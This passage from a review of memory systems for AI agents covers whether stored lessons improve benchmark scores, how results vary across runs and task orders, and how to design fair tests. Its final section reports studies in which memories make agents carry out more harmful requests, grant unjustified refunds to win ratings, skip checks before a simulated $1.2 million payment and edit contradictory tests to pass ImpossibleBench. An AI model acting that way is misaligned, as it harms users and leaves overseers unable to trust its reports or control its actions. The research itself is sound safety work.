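These drops may overstate how much good trajectories help. An irrelevant or shuffled trajectory also gives the agent a bad pattern to imitate, and removing the agents' own trajectories lowered the Qwen model's score by only 6.8 points. Either way, the agents clearly responded to the trajectories' content.

The trajectories might have drawn attention away from the lessons, so the researchers also tested ReasoningBank, which provides only lessons. Removing the lessons section lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on all four WebArena sites tested. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant remarks and strings of symbols all worked about as well as the real lessons, and sometimes slightly better. Gemini 3 Pro and two Qwen3 models were similarly insensitive to the section's content.

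So a memory can raise an agent's score even if the lessons in it contribute almost nothing. One possible reason is the heading, which presents the lessons as experience of a similar task that the model should use as a reference. This alone might make the model more careful, though the experiments don't test this. Comparing the agent with one that has no memory can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the surrounding prompt. Separating them requires a control with the same prompt and meaningless lessons, similar to the empty sheet in the Dynamic Cheatsheet experiments.

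Some of the alterations were weaker than they sound. In the printed example of corrupted lessons, most of the advice is still readable, including an instruction to confirm someone's identity by looking up an exact name. An agent could ignore the error codes and follow the rest. The irrelevant remarks and symbols are better tests because they contain no usable advice.

### Lessons that agents ignore, and lessons that mislead them

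The researchers suggest three reasons why lessons have so little effect. Many lessons are too vague to determine an action. The model also tends to weight the current trial more heavily than anything it retrieves. And in some tasks, the model already has the information it needs without a memory.

The evidence for the second reason comes from estimates of how strongly each part of the prompt influenced Qwen3 models. Lessons had little influence, past trajectories had more, and the current trial had the most. But the researchers measured influence just before the agent's final action, so they may have missed the effect of lessons that guided earlier searches.

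Question answering fits the third reason. On two sets of 100 questions that each require several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62 and 48 correctly with ExpeL's memory intact. Under seven different alterations to the trajectories or lessons, it answered 63 to 65 correctly on the first set and 43 to 47 on the second, so the trajectories made little difference here either.

Agents do sometimes follow lessons. The researchers also looked at WebArena tasks that an agent completed without lessons but failed with them. The published percentages imply at least 31 such shopping tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, the agent had to find Anker chargers. It typed the search but never submitted it, so it saw unrelated products. It then followed a lesson about what to do when a search finds nothing, and told the user there were no Anker chargers. Without the lesson, the agent pressed Enter and found them.

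Some of these reversals may be chance, and the labels aren't fully reliable. Another example asks for the refund on an order cancelled in 2022, but the answer marked as a success is for an order that a different example dates to May 2023. Still, a lesson did change what the agent did in the charger case. If lessons help on some tasks and hurt on others, the average score can stay the same while the agent's behaviour changes a lot.

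The two studies are therefore compatible. Xiong and colleagues stored whole outputs, which an agent can reuse with small changes, and the faithfulness experiments also found strong effects from whole trajectories. An agent can ignore a lesson more easily because a lesson is harder to apply than a whole output. This difference may help explain why a failed program or proof in the prompt did so much harm in the retry experiments. Storing summaries instead of cases reduces copying, but a specific lesson can still mislead an agent on every task for which the agent retrieves it.

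### When the memory keeps growing

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, tested what happens to summaries over a long task stream. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol worked through the same sequence of software tasks, drawn from a collection of 450. At intervals, Song and colleagues froze each memory and tested the agent on the stream's first 50 tasks and 50 held-out tasks.

Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank both helped at first. As their memories grew, their scores fell below those of an agent with no memory on both sets of tasks, and did so sooner on the held-out tasks. Both methods mainly add entries, and after 400 tasks they held 270 and 665 entries, respectively.

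Song and colleagues suggest that new entries crowd useful old ones out of the prompt, and that the program keeps retrieving bad lessons. They didn't test the two explanations separately. ReasoningBank stores only lessons, so its decline is hard to explain if agents ignore what lessons contain, unless the extra text distracts them.

Song and colleagues' system, Hippo, did much better over the same sequence. After 400 tasks it held 83 entries and scored 86% on the early tasks and 82% on the held-out ones. The better of the other two memory methods scored 62% and 60%. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything scored 72% and 66%. Each set has only 50 tasks, so with deletion Hippo solved seven more early tasks and eight more held-out ones.

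### Comparing attempts and replacing old entries

Hippo makes eight attempts at each task, all with the same memory. The model judges the reasoning as well as the result of each attempt. It writes a reflection on every failure and on every success it considers a fluke. It then compares all eight attempts and writes one candidate lesson that states when it applies. If all eight succeeded for good reasons, the memory doesn't change.

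Next, the model compares the candidate with similar entries in the memory. If the candidate is a duplicate, the model discards it. If it overlaps or conflicts with an old entry, the model writes a replacement with clearer conditions and deletes the old one. It doesn't edit the remaining entries. When a later task arrives, the program finds the five entries most similar to it, and the model chooses one that fits or none.

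The scores below are for GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged over eight attempts per task, so a task doesn't count as solved just because one attempt succeeded.

| Method | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 64.2% | 81.5% |
| No memory, up to 50 steps instead of 30 | 65.1% | 82.6% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 64.0% | Not reported |
| ReasoningBank | 64.4% | 82.5% |
| Hippo | 72.9% | 88.5% |

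Hippo raised both scores by 7 to 9 points with this model and with three others, from Claude Haiku 4.5 to Qwen3.5-27B. Extra steps helped GPT-5.6 Sol at least as much as either of the older memory methods did.

Song and colleagues then varied how the model wrote and updated lessons on WebArena.

| How lessons are written | How the memory changes | Success |
|---|---|---|
| From each attempt separately | Adds only | 61.3% |
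| From a comparison of attempts | Adds only | 70.1% |
| From a comparison of attempts | Edits, merges, adds and deletes | 54.6% |
| From a comparison of attempts | Adds and deletes (Hippo) | 72.9% |

Most of the gain on WebArena came from comparing attempts. An agent that drew lessons from each attempt separately scored lower than one with no memory. Letting the model edit and merge existing entries was much worse, lowering the score to nearly 10 points below that of an agent with no memory. Similarly, models using Dynamic Cheatsheet sometimes lost old notes when they rewrote the sheet. Deleting entries added only 2.8 points on WebArena, much less than in the long stream of software tasks.

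Tasks also gained more from a lesson when more of the attempts behind it had succeeded. The average gain was 3.3 points when all eight attempts had failed, 13.0 when most had failed, and 23.0 when most had succeeded. The groups contain different tasks, but the pattern agrees with the earlier evidence that failures alone are a poor source of lessons.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Hippo's judge checks for flukes because a correct answer can lead the system to store a bad lesson. In an earlier version of the system, one GitLab task was to find which projects with more than 100 stars a user had contributed to. The correct answer was that there were none, and the system stored the lesson to answer "N/A" if no project passed the threshold. On three similar tasks, the agent retrieved this lesson and answered "N/A", although matching projects existed. It failed all eight attempts at each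 task.

A later version excluded flukes and hid the reference answer from the model writing the lesson. The new lesson was to sort the projects by stars and check the counts, and all 24 attempts at the same three tasks succeeded. Because both changes happened together, it isn't clear which mattered more.

When Song and colleagues replaced the judge with plain outcome labels, success fell by 1.8 to 8.5 points, depending on the website. That change also removed the judge's explanations of failures, so detecting flukes accounts for only part of the difference.

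On WebArena, the judge could see the reference answer and draw on it in those explanations. In one task about spending on food, all eight attempts failed, and the judge explained that the total should have included shipping. The agent stored the lesson that it should add each item's share of the shipping charge. On a later question about home decorations, the agent without a memory answered $260.69 every time, while Hippo answered $265.69 every time and was marked correct. The lesson helped on the benchmark, but a user who asked the same question might have wanted $260.69.

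Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank also had access to reference answers in this comparison, so Hippo wasn't the only method with that advantage. The SWE-bench result is stronger evidence for ordinary use, because Hippo gained seven points even though the judge was given neither the correct repair nor the test outcome.

Song and colleagues argue that any such method should have to beat direct retries under the same feedback, but their published figures don't show whether Hippo does. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without a memory solved an average of 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo's average success rate per attempt on those sites was 71.8%. The measures are different, and Song and colleagues don't report how many tasks Hippo solved at least once.

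The added cost of using Hippo also depends on how many attempts a user would otherwise make. Eight attempts at a WebArena task cost $2.17 with Hippo and $1.93 without a memory. A single attempt without a memory costs about 24 cents, so a user who would normally make only one would pay about nine times as much while Hippo is learning, and would recover the extra cost only if the lessons helped on enough later tasks.

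## How stable the gains are across runs and task orders

Whether an agent benefits from storing lessons also depends on luck. Early results influence which lessons it stores, and those lessons can affect every later task. An agent without a memory starts every task in the same condition, so a lucky success on one task has no effect on the next.

Suppose an agent solves half of its tasks and learns a useful lesson from the first one only if it succeeds. The lesson raises its success rate on later tasks to 60%. About half of all runs will then score around 60%, and the rest around 50%. Testing the agent on 1,000 tasks instead of 100 won't narrow this gap, because the result of the first task affects every later task in the run. Measuring how much the score varies requires more runs, each starting with a fresh memory.

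Weaker links between tasks also make the average score more variable. If N tasks have equally variable outcomes and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent tasks. With 180 tasks, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation of the average score by 67%.

*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson that spread in this way. On WebArena's map site, an agent had to say whether someone could drive from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The site didn't show a route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula and multiplied it by 1.3 to allow for bends in the road. It correctly answered yes, and the model stored the method as a fallback. The method entered memory earlier in some runs than in others,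 seemingly by chance, and in those runs the agent retrieved it more often afterwards, although such an estimate could easily be wrong on a task that requires the actual driving distance.

### Three runs of each system

Ye and colleagues at Salesforce retested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, running each system three times on each of three web benchmarks. They used the 812 tasks in WebArena, 910 in VisualWebArena, where the agent must also interpret images, and 267 in SCUBA, which covers customer-management software. GPT-5-mini chose the actions and wrote the lessons. It received true outcome labels because the researchers had found a language model's verdicts too noisy.

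Results varied considerably between runs even when the agent had no memory. The agent solved 54.8% of WebArena tasks on average, but it solved 65.4% at least once in three runs and only 43.3% all three times. About 22% of the tasks therefore succeeded in some runs and failed in others. On the 180 GitLab tasks, the best run was 4.4 points, or eight tasks, ahead of the worst. A difference of this size between one run with a memory and one without could be mistaken for a gain from the memory.

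The three benchmarks contain 12 groups of tasks, and the standard deviation was higher with memory than without it in 17 of the 24 comparisons between a memory system and the agent without one. With ReasoningBank, the gap between the best and worst GitLab runs grew to 7.8 points, or 14 tasks, and the standard deviation rose by 69%. A correlation of 0.01 between tasks would produce an increase of about that size.

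However, three runs give only a rough estimate of spread. The standard deviation rose by more than half in 11 comparisons, but chance would produce about seven such increases if memory had no effect on spread. In three more runs on WebArena, ReasoningBank was again more variable than the baseline, in five of six groups. Other models showed a weaker pattern, with ReasoningBank increasing the spread in seven of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models still had large differences between runs, including a 13.2-point gap on Reddit tasks with GPT-OSS-120B. These results are good evidence that single runs are unreliable, but weaker evidence that memory generally makes them less reliable.

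### A stronger agent without memory

The next table gives average success over three runs. The default order follows the benchmarks' task numbers, as in earlier work.

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
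| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points on WebArena, but a difference at least that large would arise 23% of the time if memory had no effect (p = 0.23). With six runs, the gain was 1.4 points and p fell to 0.07. On SCUBA, the agent solved 29.7% of tasks with no memory, 28.0% with Agent Workflow Memory, 31.1% with ReasoningBank and 33.2% with Synapse, which reuses whole trajectories.

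These gains are much smaller than the original ones, partly because the agent already did well without memory. On the 684 WebArena tasks that Ouyang and colleagues used, GPT-5-mini solved 55.3% without memory, while their Gemini 2.5 Pro agent solved 53.9% with ReasoningBank.

The newer model only partly explains the smaller gain. When Ye and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own setup, ReasoningBank raised its score from 49.0% to 51.0%, a gain of 2 points compared with 7.2 in the original study. Ouyang and colleagues had left out the map tasks, and without those tasks, Ye and colleagues' figures imply scores of about 51% without memory and 53% with it. The agent with memory therefore scored about the same as in the original study, but the agent without memory scored about five points higher. Some of the original lessons may have made up for weaknesses that a better control program no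 longer has.

### Changing the order of the tasks

On WebArena, ReasoningBank scored 1.5 points higher than the agent without memory, but an average of 4.5 points lower when the tasks were shuffled. Agent Workflow Memory also scored well below the agent without memory on the shuffled tasks.

Ye and colleagues point out that the default order tends to put easier tasks first, possibly because the benchmark writers started with simple ones. In two of the three sequences they plotted, the agent without memory solved about 75% of the first tasks and fewer than 40% of those after about the 150th. An easy start gives a memory system many early successes to learn from, and successes have usually produced better lessons than failures. The system can then use those lessons on the harder tasks.

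This is a plausible explanation, but the shuffled orders don't isolate difficulty, because they may also separate similar tasks that were close together in the default order. The published results also include only one score per benchmark for the agent without memory, on the assumption that its tasks are independent. If earlier tasks left changes on a website, such as a new post or purchase, the task order could affect even this agent. Running it in the shuffled orders would show whether that happens.

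The effect of task order varied by benchmark and model. ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled. In one shuffled order of the WebArena tasks, it scored 3.6 points lower than the agent without memory when run with GPT-OSS-120B, but only one point lower with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Task order can change which memory system ranks first. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave four systems the same 50 tasks in two orders, with three runs of each. Clin, which stores rules about cause and effect, fell from first to fourth, while Agent Workflow Memory rose from second to first.

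Yang and colleagues then controlled the order more closely, using coding problems and eight memory systems. They estimated whether one problem helped with another by showing models the first as a worked example and measuring their performance on the second. Each memory system attempted a test problem before, between and after two blocks, one of five problems expected to help with it and one of five expected to interfere. When the helpful block came first, five systems lost some of their gain after the interfering block. When the interfering block came first, seven recovered after the helpful one. An agent's score on a problem can depend heavily on what it did just before.

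### Lessons that don't fit the environment

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's stored lessons to find out why it did worse in the shuffled orders. Many of these lessons recommended using an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data directly. The agent could act only through a web browser, but the prompt for writing lessons didn't mention this. Others recommended asking the user for confirmation, but there was no user to reply, so an agent following this advice could wait until its time ran out.

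Ambiguous tasks also led to irrelevant lessons. In one, a user asked the agent to show them something that could relieve jaw bruxism, or teeth grinding. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but it failed because it gave general medical advice instead. The resulting lesson was to ask about a patient's symptoms and history before recommending treatment.

Even the true outcome labels contained errors. Asked how much a user had spent on a certain date, the agent correctly answered $0.00, but the benchmark's checker required "0" and marked the answer wrong. The model concluded that the agent should look for purchases made under other accounts.

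Ye and colleagues showed the model that wrote the lessons each task's scoring rules and any errors from the agent's browser actions. They also changed its prompt to rule out APIs and requests for confirmation. ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss, though both scores stayed below the 54.8% that the agent scored without memory. The scoring rules can contain parts of the correct answer, so the recovery might be smaller in ordinary use.

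### Separating learning from forgetting

An agent that learns steadily and one that learns and then forgets can have the same average score over a task stream. *Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of separate measures called SeqMem-Eval. It defines Acc(x; M) as 1 if the agent answers task x correctly with memory M, and 0 otherwise.

- Online accuracy is the average score on the stream, with each task attempted using the memory available at that point.
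- Held-out accuracy is the score on a fixed set of held-out tasks.
- Backward transfer is the average change in the score on an old task after t more updates: Acc(x_τ; M_τ₊ₜ) − Acc(x_τ; M_τ).
- Forgetting is the best score on an old task during those t updates minus its score at the end.

For example, an agent might fail a task at first, solve it after 10 updates and fail it again after 20. Over the whole period, backward transfer is zero because the first and last scores are the same, but forgetting is one.

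Dong and colleagues tested memory systems on six sets of tasks. They ran ExpeL with one attempt at each task in the stream and with up to three. The results below are for Qwen3-8B.

| Tasks | Online: no memory / one attempt / up to three | Held-out: no memory / one-attempt version / three-attempt version |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 81.8 / 86.4 / 90.9% | 75.0 / 78.1 / 75.0% |
| MATH500 | 68.6 / 73.4 / 80.2% | 67.5 / 70.0 / 67.5% |
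| APIBench (choosing software tools) | 64.5 / 70.6 / 82.0% | 67.8 / 66.7 / 73.3% |
| Engineering questions | 50.3 / 53.6 / 67.2% | 50.0 / 58.3 / 54.2% |
| Physics questions | 65.6 / 67.8 / 79.7% | 69.0 / 65.9 / 72.1% |
| ALFWorld | 52.9 / 59.3 / 79.3% | 75.0 / 58.3 / 62.5% |

The three-attempt version gained 9 to 26 points online, compared with 2 to 6 for the one-attempt version. Much of the difference could come from the extra attempts, but there was no plain-retry control to measure how much. On held-out tasks, where the agent had only one attempt, the three-attempt version beat the agent without memory on three sets, tied on two and did worse on ALFWorld, by three tasks out of only 24.

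After the agent stored a task, its accuracy on that same task usually rose by less than five points and sometimes fell. Forgetting generally increased as the stream of tasks continued.

Some of this apparent forgetting may be chance. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task on every check, whatever is in its memory, two checks will give an average forgetting score of 25 points. Four checks will give about 44, because there are more chances for a lucky success before a final failure. Running the same checks on an agent without memory would show how much of the measured forgetting is noise.

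Dong and colleagues trace one likely case of real forgetting, on a question about how much steam condenses in a pipe. ExpeL's list could hold 20 rules, and early on it included several about heat and steam. The agent answered correctly at four of the first five checks. As the stream moved on to electrical engineering, new rules replaced the old ones, and the agent was wrong at all four remaining checks. It was still retrieving relevant examples, so the missing rules could explain the change. However, the one early mistake came when the list held six rules about heat and steam, the most at any check.

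A good average can hide losses on some task sequences. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), the method with the highest backward transfer still lost performance in 21.3% of cases.

### Memory systems for coding agents

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests four memory systems on 111 coding tasks from 90 software projects, where learning from experience should help because the same code and tools come up repeatedly. The systems had to build and retrieve lessons from 3,634 records of earlier work on the same projects. In 11 of 12 pairings of a model with a memory system, the agent did no better than the same model with its memory off.

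The histories did contain useful experience. In the Python bug study, Wenbo Ye and colleagues note that adding verified experience directly helped four of five models by 1.1 to 4.5 points, or about one to five of the 111 tasks. The memory systems mostly failed to produce or find experience of that quality, but even good experience helped only modestly.

### What a convincing test needs

Repeated runs are necessary because the tasks in one run share a memory and so aren't independent. The p-values that Ye and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 or 1.3 points between full WebArena runs. Researchers would therefore need about a dozen runs with memory and a dozen without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gain. A GPT-5-mini run without memory costs about $25, so the whole test would cost roughly $600, plus whatever is spent on writing and reading lessons.

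Repeating the same tasks can't show whether a gain will carry over to different ones, so a test also needs a large and varied set of tasks. In the Python bug study, the type of memory accounted for only 0.6% of the variation in whether a retry succeeded. Most came from differences between the failures.

Researchers should shuffle the tasks several times, because users won't usually arrange their requests from easy to hard. The agent without memory should run in the same orders, in case the websites or other parts of the environment change during the run. Shuffling makes less sense when tasks have a real chronology. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) pairs 555 coding tasks with 4,869 earlier ones from the same projects and restores the code as it stood at the time of each earlier task. If the tasks were shuffled, an agent could learn from code that wouldn't have existed yet.

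The no-memory baseline needs the same model and control program as the agent with memory, because an improvement in either could otherwise look like a benefit of the lessons. If the method makes several attempts at a task, the test also needs a baseline that retries without memory, with the same number of attempts and the same feedback, since extra attempts raise the success rate on their own.

Held-out tasks show whether the agent has learned anything it can use on new tasks. The memory should stay fixed during this evaluation so the agent can't learn from the held-out tasks. Repeating the evaluation at several points in the task stream would also show whether performance peaked early and then declined.

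Finally, the comparison should allow each method the same total compute, including what it uses to write and update lessons. In Dong and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-8B, the three-attempt version of ExpeL used 7.4 times as many tokens as the agent without memory, and the retrieval version of Dynamic Cheatsheet used about 36 times as many. An agent without memory could use those extra tokens for more attempts or a majority vote. Researchers should also report the compute used to build a memory separately from the compute used to apply it, so that readers can work out when the memory's benefits would justify building it.

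## Effects on safety behaviour and on capability tests

Suppose a laboratory tests an agent with an empty memory and then releases it. After a few hundred tasks, the agent's weights are the same, but its prompt contains notes that didn't exist during the tests. These notes can change how the agent responds to dangerous requests and how much it can do.

### Harmful requests after harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of ordinary tasks make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. The team includes many of the researchers behind the faithfulness experiments, but it is not the ExpeL team. Agents built on seven models gathered experience only from harmless tasks, on WebArena's sites or in a simulated household. The team then gave the agents harmful requests, with three memories in the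 prompt.

In the first experiment, Agent Workflow Memory learned from a fixed set of tasks and was not updated during the safety tests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the agents carried out without and with memory, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Browser requests (100) | Other web requests (657) | Household requests (269) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0% | 34.6 → 37.7% | 30.1 → 39.0% |
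| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0% | 56.9 → 63.6% | 21.2 → 29.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0% | 39.7 → 42.5% | 24.5 → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0 → 53.0% | 45.9 → 51.1% | 25.3 → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0% | 56.6 → 58.4% | 15.6 → 21.2% |

The rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by about 2 to 14 points. Some increases are small, such as Claude's six extra browser requests, but all 21 are unlikely to have risen by chance.

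ReasoningBank, which kept updating its memory, had a similar effect. The rate of harmful completions rose early and never returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 tasks with Qwen3-32B, the rate on the 657 web requests rose from about 52% to just over 55%. This increase is only about 20 requests, and results with memory can vary a lot between runs.

The researchers attribute the change to what they call execution bias. Memories of completed tasks describe how to act but not when to refuse. In one example, a user asked the agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved lessons to activate key components such as lighting, to find and move objects, and to break tasks into steps. It cited all three and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. Retrieving more memories at once also led to more unsafe behaviour.

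To check whether the longer prompt was responsible, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the browser requests with ReasoningBank's memories, 38% with the longer instructions and 37% with neither. The other results were similar, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. But in the printed examples, the text introducing the memories includes an instruction to discuss each item "and then take action", which the expanded instructions lack. A better control would keep that text and add irrelevant lessons, since meaningless lessons often worked as well as real ones in the faithfulness experiments.

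### Less cautious, or more capable

A higher rate of harmful completions could mean that the agent refuses less often or that it is better at finishing what it attempts. Without memory, Qwen3-8B carried out far more of the browser requests than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but only half as many of the household ones. The smaller model probably failed some household requests because it couldn't write a workable plan, a problem memory can fix. Three annotators reviewed responses that had changed from safe to unsafe. Depending on the model, they attributed 18% to 39% of the household cases mainly to memories that had corrected the format of the agent's output.

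Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, measured both effects with five small models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Qwen3-30B. They gave the agents skills, which are reusable instructions, that a model had distilled from successful harmless trials. Accuracy on harmless tasks rose by an average of 10.3 points, and the share of harmful requests on which the agent took an unsafe action also rose by 10.3 points. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so the problem isn't specific to lessons that agents write for themselves.

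Unlike the previous experiment, this one included a control with skills picked at random from the same store. Agents took unsafe actions in 53.4% of cases with skills chosen for the request, 43.4% with random skills, and 43.1% with no skills (averaging the published results). The agents evidently used the content of relevant skills.

With Qwen3-30B, 50 of the 151 requests that the agent had originally handled safely led to unsafe actions once it had skills. In 24 of those 50, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so counting only completed harm would have missed them. Of the 165 cases that were originally unsafe, 11 became safe.

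The clearest evidence of reduced caution comes from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), in which a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software issues for three rounds and wrote down strategies. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the strategies and 54.4% with them. It successfully produced harmful code for 0.6% of requests without them and 20.6% with them. In the remaining 25% of cases with the strategies, it neither refused nor succeeded. The comparison agent had no added text, so part of the drop in refusals may come from having a long passage about programming in the prompt.

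### Possible remedies

Shao and colleagues added an instruction to treat the memories only as references and decide independently. The refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original level.

Another option is to store refusals as well as completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the stream and controlled which outcomes the agent remembered. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agent less safe, while memories of refusing them prevented much of the decline. But the agent with refusals in its memory completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too readily.

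Improving the lessons doesn't seem to make agents safer by itself. Zhang and colleagues refined their skills over 100 steps, using feedback from harmless tasks. Accuracy on those tasks rose by a further 9.6 points, but unsafe actions also rose, by 4.9. One would expect this if better instructions for, say, publishing a web page work equally well whatever the page contains.

A program that checked each proposed action before the agent could carry it out was more effective. It cut the rate of unsafe actions by 24 to 46 points, depending on the benchmark, and the agents kept some of their gains on harmless tasks. This reduction was larger than the increase caused by skills, so the program also blocked unsafe actions that the agents would have taken without any memory. Another advantage is that nobody has to predict what a note will lead an agent to do.

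### When a note goes beyond its source

Memory can also make an agent unsafe when nobody makes a harmful request. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent over 100 conversations and tested it on the same ten queries after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly declined at round 60, so a safety test at round 50 would have shown no problem. In the ten rounds before the decline, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to offer refunds to earn high ratings. This was a single simulation with an older model.

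In a larger experiment, the researchers wrote the memories by hand. They tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, where the most successful past action was wrong for the new request. For example, a medical agent had earned good feedback for reassuring advice, and it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. On average, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases with these memories and in none without them. The experiment measured how agents use misleading memories, but not how often they would collect such memories themselves.

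In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had recent models write their own notes. During 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, a simulated user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent finished each chore and wrote a note. In a new session, it faced a high-stakes task where it should have checked something first. In one case, it sent a simulated $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

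Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With their notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. Greater ability can't explain the increase, since the agents only had to ask a question or run a check, which they had almost always done without memory.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The model overgeneralizes in writing a note if the note covers situations where the original conversation doesn't justify the behaviour. The agent overgeneralizes in reading the note if it acts on it in a situation the note doesn't cover. A note that says "do not ask for confirmation" covers every situation, and adding "when deleting old files" would narrow it. Of 599 notes, 93% were rated broader than the user's instruction.

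The full transcripts of the same conversations had a weaker effect than the notes, leading to unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases. In the faithfulness experiments, by contrast, agents responded more to whole trajectories than to lessons. The results may differ because these notes state what the user wants as a standing rule, while a transcript includes the minor chore that prompted the request.

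The program always placed the note in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how often a retrieval system would select a note about deleting files for a task about payments. All the high-stakes tasks were simulations.

### Scores with several attempts and a memory

A first-trial score can understate what an agent will achieve over many attempts, because even a small chance of success on each one adds up. How much this matters depends on the task. Someone looking for a security flaw in their own copy of a program can keep trying and see when an attack works, but on a live system the first failed attempt may alert the owner.

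Lessons can widen the gap, as reflections did for GPT-5.4 nano on VRL-Bench's WebShop requests. They can also change how models rank. In the appendix to the Reflexion paper, Shinn and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered 39% of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly without reflections, while the older text-davinci-003 answered 30%. With reflections and repeated attempts, GPT-4 reached 51% and the older model reached 55%. The four-point difference could be chance, but the older model clearly gained more. Both agents relied on outcome labels, so the scores apply only where such feedback is available.

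Memory often lowers performance, so a score with memory should not be treated as an upper limit. Memory can also raise a score without making the agent more capable. Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated software tests over ten sessions, where changing the test was correct. The agents then attempted 348 tasks from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated on 29% of tasks without memory and 74% with its notes from the repair sessions, while Claude Fable 5's rate hardly changed. If an agent can edit the tests in an ordinary coding benchmark, similar notes could raise its score by leading it to alter the tests rather than write better programs.

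A score after learning also depends on the particular memory the agent built, and another run may produce a different memory. Suppose an agent discovers a dangerous technique in 10% of runs. There is a 73% chance (0.9³) that it would not discover the technique in any of three test runs. Yet a user who obtained a memory containing the technique could copy it to any number of agents, because the memory is only text. For a dangerous capability, the highest-scoring run may therefore matter more than the average.

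A system card, a laboratory's report on its tests of a model, is much more informative if it states whether the agent had a memory, where that memory came from, how many attempts the agent had and what feedback it received. It should also give the number of separate learning runs. For safety tests, the memory has to come from realistic use, because tests with an empty memory can't reveal the failures described above.

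Testing also has to continue after release. Shao and colleagues recommend running safety tests automatically before a change to the memory takes effect, and keeping earlier versions of the memory so that operators can restore them. They did not test this arrangement.

Restoring an old version may not be practical if the agent has learned a lot since then, and deleting one bad note may not be enough if the agent has already used it to write others. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found little evidence on whether repairs reach these later notes. They recommend letting the agent resume learning after a repair and then testing it again, in case the problem returns.

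### What overseers can learn from the notes

Shinn and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people could monitor an agent's reflections to check its intentions before it uses a tool. Readable records can also help explain a change afterwards. In the refund simulation, the researchers used the logs to trace the sudden decline to a single conversation.

Predicting behaviour from notes is harder. The faithfulness experiments showed that an agent may ignore a note, so an alarming one doesn't prove that the agent's behaviour has changed. Unsafe behaviour can also follow a note that looks harmless. The advice that preceded the candle plan would pass any reasonable review, and a filter for malicious content would remove nothing from it.

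A reviewer who looks for overly broad notes may still miss the dangerous ones. Liang and colleagues compared the scope ratings with the agents' later behaviour and found that broader notes did not consistently lead to more unsafe actions. They concluded that reading the text alone is not a sufficient audit.

Overseers can get better evidence by running the same task several times with a suspicious note and several times without it, to allow for chance. If the unsafe action is much rarer without the note, the note was probably contributing to it, regardless of its wording. This test is easy with a text memory because deleting an entry is quick and doesn't change the model. But it covers only the tasks the overseer thinks to try. For example, an overseer who finds a note about deleting files would have little reason to test whether it also affects payments.
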